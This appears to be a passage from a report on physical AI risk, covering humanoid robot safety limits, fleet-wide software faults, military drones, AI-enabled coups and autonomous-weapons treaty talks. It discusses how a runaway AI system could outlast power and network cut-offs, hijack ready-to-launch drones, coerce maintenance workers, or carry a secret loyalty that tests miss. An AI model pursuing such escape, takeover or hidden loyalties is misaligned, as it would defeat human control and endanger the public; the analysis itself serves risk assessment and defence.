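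All this depends on the robot detecting the person in time, and Digit 5 uses AI algorithms for that. The safety system therefore includes learned software, which is much harder to verify than a button and was kept out of the emergency stop for good reason. Agility Robotics accepts that it must measure how often such models fail and keep checking them after delivery, because a model that worked in testing can do worse in conditions its developers didn't anticipate.

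A supervisor can also halt a Digit with a separate hand-held control from another company, FORT Robotics, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*. Agility's partnership with FORT also covers monitoring from outside the robot, which could help where a shelf blocks the robot's view.

Digit 5's design addresses accidents much better than takeover. A humanoid that sits down whenever someone walks up to it would make a poor soldier, but only if nobody has tampered with the software that makes it sit. Digit 5 also wouldn't suit a care home, because Agility means it to keep a safe distance from people.

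### What a runaway robot would run out of

Even if the button fails or nobody can get near it, the robot still needs electricity. Agility's previous Digit ran for up to four hours on a charge, according to van der Hoeven (2025), in *ProMat*, while Digit 5 runs for about 90 minutes. Unitree advertises about two hours for the much smaller G1, though it needs to cool down long before that if it works hard. Cutting the power to a warehouse's chargers would stop the robots there within a few hours. A Digit 5 walking away at 5 km/h would travel at most 7.5 km before its battery ran out.

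This limit is getting weaker in ordinary use. Digit 5 goes to the charger by itself and recharges in nine minutes, so it could work for 90 minutes in every 99, or nearly 22 hours a day. That fits the target of more than 20 hours reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026).

But a robot on this schedule has to recharge 14 or 15 times a day, so it depends on its charger more than the old model did. The charger must also deliver at least ten times the robot's average power consumption to replace 90 minutes' worth of energy in nine minutes. For a robot that uses 500 watts, that is at least 5 kilowatts, more than an ordinary British wall socket can supply. A runaway robot might be able to charge slowly elsewhere if it had the right connector.

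Battery swapping could weaken the limit further. In 2025 UBTECH showed the Walker S2, a humanoid that changes its own battery. With a rack of charged batteries, such a robot could keep running for some time after the mains failed.

Robots' dependence on remote servers is probably the most useful limit on them in a crisis, because a network operator can cut a robot off from the software that plans its actions without going near it. But safety engineers have reason to reduce that dependence. A robot that needed a distant server to detect a child would be dangerous whenever the signal dropped, so Digit 5 does this on an onboard chip. As onboard computers improve, makers can move more of the planning there too, and cutting the connection will then do less to stop a robot.

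A shortage of spare parts would be the slowest limit to take effect. It wouldn't stop an attack that lasted an afternoon, but if robots wore out as quickly as Musk fears Optimus might, they would be of little use for keeping an AI system in power for years. More durable robots could keep it in power longer.

Switching off every humanoid robot in the world today would cause very little disruption, given what most of them do. That will change if hospitals and food warehouses come to depend on them.

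### One fault, many robots

An emergency stop button usually halts only one robot. If a person needed ten seconds to reach each button, stopping 500 robots would take 83 minutes, and most Digit 5s would have run out of battery by then. A large fleet needs some way to stop every robot at once, but a system that can send a stop order to the whole fleet may also be able to send it a harmful order.

Some robot fleets already share control software or learned skills. Agility Robotics sells a cloud-based platform, Agility Arc, through which customers run all their robots. Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026) reports that UBTECH's robots can learn skills from one another, and that another Chinese maker, Leju, trains and upgrades its robots' skills in the cloud. A robot in one factory can therefore benefit from what a robot in another has practised, but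 a bad skill could spread in the same way.

Suppose each of 500 robots has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring a stop order during an emergency. It matters whether the faults are separate, like worn switches, or all come from a single error in a software update.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots that don't stop | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one doesn't stop | 99.3% | 1% |
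| Chance that more than 20 don't stop | Less than one in a million | 1% |
| Chance that none of them stops | Practically zero | 1% |

Both columns have the same average, so a safety record that gave only the average would not show the difference between them. With separate faults, staff would almost always have a few robots to deal with and could learn how. With a shared fault, 99 emergencies out of 100 would go perfectly, but in the other the fault would affect all 500 robots.

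Engineers have good methods for dealing with separate faults. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* rates the previous Digit's safety functions at "performance level d". Under the usual machinery standard, that means a dangerous failure, one that leaves the safety function unable to do its job, happens on average once every one to ten million hours. Agility's robots had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026, so even one such failure would have been unlikely. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would log 73 million hours in a year, and between 7 and 73 dangerous failures would be expected. Most would probably do no harm, because nobody would need the stop before a technician found the fault. The rating doesn't measure how likely a bad update is to reach all ten thousand robots.

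The market is concentrated enough for this to matter. According to ITHome, AgiBot had 28.8 per cent of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and Unitree had 26.1 per cent, or about 55 per cent together. In the first half of the year, their combined share was about 74 per cent, based on figures in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

Market share is only a rough guide to how far a fault could spread. One error might not reach 55 per cent of new humanoids, because each company sells several models and many of Unitree's customers are researchers who write their own programs. But rival makers can buy the same chips or run the same general AI model, so a flaw in one of those could affect robots from several companies.

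### What happened with cars

Carmakers have dealt with this problem on a much larger scale. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway. Many other vehicles had the same weakness, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million of them.

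The company couldn't repair the cars remotely, so it posted USB sticks to owners, who had to install the new software themselves or visit a dealer. Meanwhile Sprint, the network that connected the cars, blocked the route that the researchers had used, which protected owners who never installed the update.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million American cars because regulators had found that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla sent out new software over the air, so nobody had to visit a garage. Four months later, the regulator opened an investigation into whether the repair was good enough, partly because some cars had crashed after receiving it.

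A humanoid maker would want to be able to do what Tesla did. AgiBot shipped nearly 20,000 robots between the start of 2025 and the end of September 2026, based on adding Omdia's figures for 2025 to Counterpoint's for 2026. If a fleet of that size had a dangerous fault, mailing out USB sticks would be a poor way to fix it. But an intruder who gained control of a system that can repair 20,000 robots overnight could also use it to break them overnight.

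Sending updates out in stages helps. If the maker updated 1 per cent of the robots first and waited a day, an honest mistake would affect 200 robots, and the other 19,800 could wait for a corrected version. Staging is a weaker defence against an intruder, who could skip the trial or write code that runs normally for a week.

Sprint's part in the Jeep case may be the more useful precedent. Sprint could block the attack without relying on the carmaker, the owners or any software in the cars. Owners of large robot fleets could arrange something similar, with a network cut-off and a charger power supply that the robots' software can't control. The robots would need to stop safely when they lose contact, or the cut-off would make them all fall over at once.

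Cars also have a driver, who can usually brake or steer when the software fails, while a humanoid in a warehouse aisle has nobody inside it to take over.

### Rules that arrive after the robots

Safety standards for humanoids are still unfinished, largely because older standards assumed machines that stand still or stay upright without actively balancing. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, call stability the critical bottleneck and note that a failed humanoid could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. According to BSI, the British standards body, no existing standard fully covers self-balancing industrial robots. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't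 apply to industrial sites.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard to fill this gap, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In late 2026 the text was a committee draft, and TecnoAndroid reports that it must still go to a vote among 89 member countries. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, records that a European project to adopt the standard began in January 2026.

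Agility plans to deliver Digit 5 to early customers in the first half of 2027 and to sell it more widely by the end of that year. If both timetables hold, humanoids will be working outside cages for several months, and perhaps more than a year, before the standard for them exists. Agility's engineers are helping to write the standard, so Digit 5 may well meet the final version. A less careful company could start selling during that gap, and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

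China has moved sooner, with a humanoid standard that requires emergency stops, limits on force and a safe response when a robot loses its connection, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). A fleet owner would need something close to that safe response before cutting the network. But a two-legged robot still needs power and working balance software to freeze in place.

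ISO's draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It doesn't cover household, medical or military robots, or robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote. ISO will develop a separate second part, meant to cover how companies install the robots in a particular workplace. The published scope includes foreseeable misuse, but it doesn't mention intruders or a software update that disables a whole fleet.

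ISO's new standard will cover only workplaces. This restriction matters most at present, because most of the recent growth in robot shipments has come from public places. For example, the standard won't apply to AgiBot's robots in the Chimelong theme parks, even once it is finished.

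## Armed drones and military robots

When robotics executives say that engineers know how to make machines safe, they mean that engineers can prevent accidental injuries. That assurance doesn't apply to the drones that armies buy to hurt people, and armies buy far more of these than anyone buys humanoids.

Most of these drones aren't autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the term depends on what a weapon does, not what it looks like, and that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. For example, a drone that attacks a tank is autonomous if its software picked the tank, but not if a pilot steered it there by remote control.

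### Counting the drones in Ukraine

Estimates of how many drones Ukraine makes differ widely. Its deputy defence minister, Serhiy Boev, planned for more than 7 million in 2026, according to Online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) put output at about 4 million in 2025 and expected 5 or 6 million in 2026. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, expected 8 or 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone. These are small aircraft whose pilots see through an onboard camera and usually crash them into the target.

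The figures for Russia are further apart. Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that Russia planned to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, while TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Ukrainian officials have reasons to prefer large numbers. One told NATO parliamentarians that Ukraine could make 20 million drones a year if its allies provided the money.

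Even the low estimates of drone production far exceed the humanoid industry's output. At 5 million a year, Ukraine would need about three days to make as many drones as the world's humanoid makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that the ministry delivered almost 3.7 times as many drones to the army as a year earlier, though this counts what one buyer received, not everything the factories made.

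*Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) cites ministry figures showing that aerial drones now account for about 90 per cent of the Russian targets Ukraine strikes. Successful strikes rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June, when there was one every 13 seconds on average. The ministry says it verifies the hits, but the figures come from one side of the war.

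Ground robots mostly carry supplies. Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026) reports that the ministry had ordered more than 22,000 by the summer, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. The great majority were for logistics, followed by engineering vehicles and then armed ones. Soldiers used ground robots for 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 19,969 in July, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August, a count that includes combat.

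On 13 April, President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry, and that the defenders had surrendered.

### What a drone can do without its pilot

A pilot normally steers an FPV drone by radio. Jammers can drown out the signal, and hills and buildings can block it as the drone descends, often in the last few seconds before it hits. Some drones avoid both problems by trailing a thin optical fibre that carries the signal instead, so the pilot can steer until impact. Others carry software that takes over part of the pilot's job.

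| Function | What software can do | What a person normally does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Finds the way by comparing camera images with a stored map when jamming blocks satellite signals | Chooses the area and the route |
| Final approach | Follows an object in the camera image and steers into it, even without a radio link | Picks the object |
| Target choice | Marks possible vehicles or soldiers on a screen, and could attack one without asking | Decides whether to attack |

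GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the governmental experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the UN, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A drone that handles only the final approach falls outside that description, because a person has already chosen the target. But if its software can also recognise vehicles, a change of settings might be enough to make it autonomous. An inspector who examined the wreck might not be able to tell whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

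Choosing targets seems to be the task that armies have automated least. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, but not widely. Their statement that use is limited is fairly good evidence, because activists who want a ban have no reason to play down the danger. Anews adds that public information often doesn't show how far a person was involved in a particular attack. The best-known case is still Libya in 2020. A UN panel wrote that Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, had hunted down retreating fighters, but it didn't prove that the drones had selected them unaided.

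A commander of ground robots in Ukraine, call sign Grek, says in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) that people still provide the judgement, control and responsibility. An army could have enough staff to keep it that way, since spending one minute on each of June's 200,218 strikes would take about 3,300 hours, or a month's work for 20 people. Flying the drones takes far more people, so a shortage of soldiers is a reason to automate the flying. The pressure to automate the decision to strike comes from jamming and the need for speed.

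Human approval can also mean very little. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot missile battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had hardly any time to check before they fired, killing both airmen.

### What the 2022 pledge covers

The companies that promised in 2022 to keep weapons off their robots don't make the drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the joint letter from Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The companies promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others who do. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They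 said they had no objection to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

The letter covers only general-purpose robots, so it doesn't apply to robots designed as weapons from the start. It sets no penalty and assigns no one to check compliance. Buyers have promised nothing, so only their contracts can bind them, and the threat of losing a warranty probably wouldn't do much to deter an army at war. Open Robotics can hardly review its customers, because it maintains free software that anyone may download and use for any purpose.

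Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, wasn't among the six. In 2021, a partner company had shown a Ghost Robotics machine with a rifle on its back at a trade fair. Most of today's humanoid makers weren't among the six either. Tesla had shown its first Optimus prototype only a week before the letter, and AgiBot, now the largest maker, didn't exist until 2023.

Others soon weaponized general-purpose robots, which the six firms had promised not to do. By December 2022 a Chinese company had made a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped by a drone, as Michigan Tech's *leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) noted. In 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought it looked like one of Unitree's, but Unitree said it didn't sell to the military.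 If both were right, the army had obtained a Unitree robot without the company breaking its promise.

The pledge may still make respectable companies slower to take military work. It acknowledges that the companies' commitment isn't enough and asks governments to prohibit misuse.

### Escalation before anyone can react

Flemming Splidsboel, the Danish researcher, fears that AI in military decisions could turn a simple confrontation into a war. Suppose two countries program their border defences to answer every attack with twice as many drones, and each answer takes 30 seconds. If a fault launches a single drone, ten replies follow within five minutes, the last involving 1,024 drones. Neither government wanted to fight, and apart from the first launch, both systems worked as intended.

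Warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a person would be too slow. But there is little public evidence that any country lets software launch a counterattack on its own. A small drone flying at 100 km/h needs six minutes to cover 10 km, which gives commanders some time to call a halt, though they would have less with missiles and cyberattacks.

Such a clash would probably have to involve nuclear weapons to become a catastrophe. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Their agreement isn't a treaty, and it doesn't prevent a frightened leader from following bad advice from an AI system, which could happen without any robots.

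### Seizing power without soldiers' consent

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to obey. In August 1991, the plotters who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but elite troops were unwilling to do it, and the coup collapsed within days. Perlo and colleagues worry about a coup because armed robots that obeyed every order would remove the need for willing soldiers.

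In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways plotters might prepare a coup. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys only him. Someone at the company building it could give the model a secret loyalty that tests don't detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. In each case, the plotters would do most of the work before any robots appeared on the streets.

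They would still need a lot of robots. James Quinlivan of RAND found that forces trying to restore order in a troubled country have often needed about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 10 million people, that is 200,000. Suppose a robot could do everything a soldier does:

| Robots per human operator | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 |

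In the first row, the plotters still need consent, because 200,000 operators can refuse just as soldiers can. In the last row, they need only 2,000 loyal people, plus technicians to keep the machines running. Grek says robots already let fewer soldiers coordinate systems that used to take more people, so armies have started to move toward the last row.

No robot can yet do a soldier's job in a city. The April attack suggests that people will surrender to machines, but holding a country means searching houses, guarding prisoners and manning checkpoints for months. Ukraine's ground robots mostly haul ammunition and food. Drones could kill a president or clear a crowd from a square, but they can't run a ministry. A coup with no soldiers at all looks very unlikely by the end of 2031. A coup that needs fewer soldiers is easier to imagine, and it could succeed where the 1991 plot failed.

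### Mass attacks on civilians

People already use drones to kill civilians on purpose. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had hunted civilians with drones in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, killing almost 150. Pilots flew those drones, so human control doesn't protect civilians from a pilot who intends to kill them. It does limit the scale of the killing, because every attack needs someone willing to watch the victim through a camera. Weapons that chose their own targets would remove that limit. According to Anews, the UN human rights office fears that without a ban, armed groups and criminals will be able to get such weapons more easily.

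Ukraine's figures allow a very rough estimate of how many drones it would take to kill on a catastrophic scale. The defence ministry says its aerial drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers between January and mid-July. If Ukraine was making 5.5 million drones a year, it made about 3 million in that time, or about 15 per casualty. At that rate, a million casualties would take about 15 million drones.

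Soldiers have jammers, nets and trenches, and many of the drones used against them have targeted vehicles, so attackers would need far fewer drones per death against an unprotected crowd. A group with a few hundred drones might commit a massacre. But killing millions of people would still take an arsenal that only a state could assemble, with lorries to move the drones and people to prepare them. Several states could have such an arsenal by 2031, if they don't already. As far as is publicly known, they lack software that can reliably find and attack that many people without pilots.

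### If an AI system got hold of the weapons

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no weapons, but general AI models already support armed operations. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" in the spring of 2026, when the Pentagon was using it to support a bombing campaign in Iran. Supporting a campaign is far from launching a bomb, but a model with the wrong aims might influence a strike by misleading the people who order it.

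Taking direct control of the weapons would be harder. A typical FPV drone is stored in a crate until a soldier fits a battery and an explosive charge and sets it up for launch, and it flies only once. An AI system that broke into the software of a million such drones could not launch them until people had prepared them. Drones that are ready to launch would be more dangerous. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones hidden in lorries whose roofs opened by remote control. People had to load the lorries, but after that an intruder with the right access could have launched the drones at other targets.

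Armed drones therefore make it easier for an AI system to do a lot of damage. They are much less useful for staying in power, because they can't do maintenance work such as replacing the seal on a cooling pump. At most, the system could use them to threaten the people who do that work.

### Why armies want autonomy

Defenders of military autonomy argue first that it saves soldiers' lives. Driving supplies to the front is one of the most dangerous jobs in Ukraine, and the ministry says each robot mission potentially saves Ukrainian soldiers. Zelensky counted more than 22,000 missions as 22,000 lives saved. That figure must be too high, since not every supply run would have killed someone, and commanders may send robots on trips they wouldn't have risked with people, but the basic claim is sound. The same argument applies to Russian forces. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots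 in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that these losses force Russia to use troops and armour for supplies instead.

The number itself is doubtful. The General Staff's separate count since 2022 is only 3,213.

The second argument is precision. A drone that loses its signal may crash into whatever is below, but one that guides itself can still hit the tank its pilot chose. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might follow the laws of war better than people do, because they don't panic or take revenge. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This isn't very persuasive from a country whose forces hunted civilians in Kherson, but Arkin's argument deserves an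 answer. Hitting the right spot is easier than knowing whether the man standing there is trying to surrender. Software that aims perfectly can still select the wrong target, and every drone that runs it can make the same mistake.

Defenders also say opponents will build these weapons whatever anyone else does. Portal Obronny reports that Russia planned to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 people in 2026 and cut operators' training from three months to two. Ukraine can't counter this expansion with restraint alone, and a commander in its Khartia corps says the army couldn't exist now without ground robots.

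This is a strong argument for having drones and automating their flight, but a weaker one for letting them choose whom to kill, because most of the advantage so far has come from drones whose targets people chose. It also does not rule out a treaty. Countries banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies relied on them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 American court case was partly about whether an AI company can refuse to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons. According to The Week, Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted to keep safeguards against using Claude for such weapons or for surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of military contracts, and Anthropic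 sued.

Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which leaves open that it might be one day. The government argued that the restrictions could disable military systems in the middle of an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August a judge in California called one "illegal and baseless". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires a hostile motive, whereas the majority in Washington thought the second required only a reasonable fear that the product was a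 risk. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Neither court decided whether AI should choose targets, but the dispute bears on the danger of a coup. Soldiers can protect the public by refusing to fire on a crowd. The Pentagon treats the same ability in an AI model as a defect. It has a point, because soldiers could die if a system stopped working in battle, and nobody elected Anthropic. But an army whose machines never refuse orders would need another safeguard against whoever gives those orders.

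### Rules that wait until 2028

The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, so an army may not use them to attack civilians. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, governmental experts at the UN agreed on elements that an agreement could contain, including human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do.

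The agreement is weaker than it sounds. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Türkiye said for the record that the text shouldn't require constant direct human control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted much stricter rules. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and letting the rest attack only things that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026), which would include a tank but not a civilian car that soldiers had borrowed.

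In October 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A month later, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. Campaigners wanted them to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and seven countries proposed opening talks on one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The meeting ended on 21 November by extending the expert work for two more years. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the result should be binding.

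Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol limiting autonomous weapons, while Russia dragged out the talks, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026). So Ukraine, which depends on drones for its survival, doesn't seem to think that such rules would leave it defenceless.

A binding protocol would probably come too late for the near term. The convention's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, took three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, if the experts recommend a new protocol in 2028 and countries agree on the text within a year, it would take effect in 2032. Countries that want to move faster could negotiate through the UN General Assembly or on their own, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.
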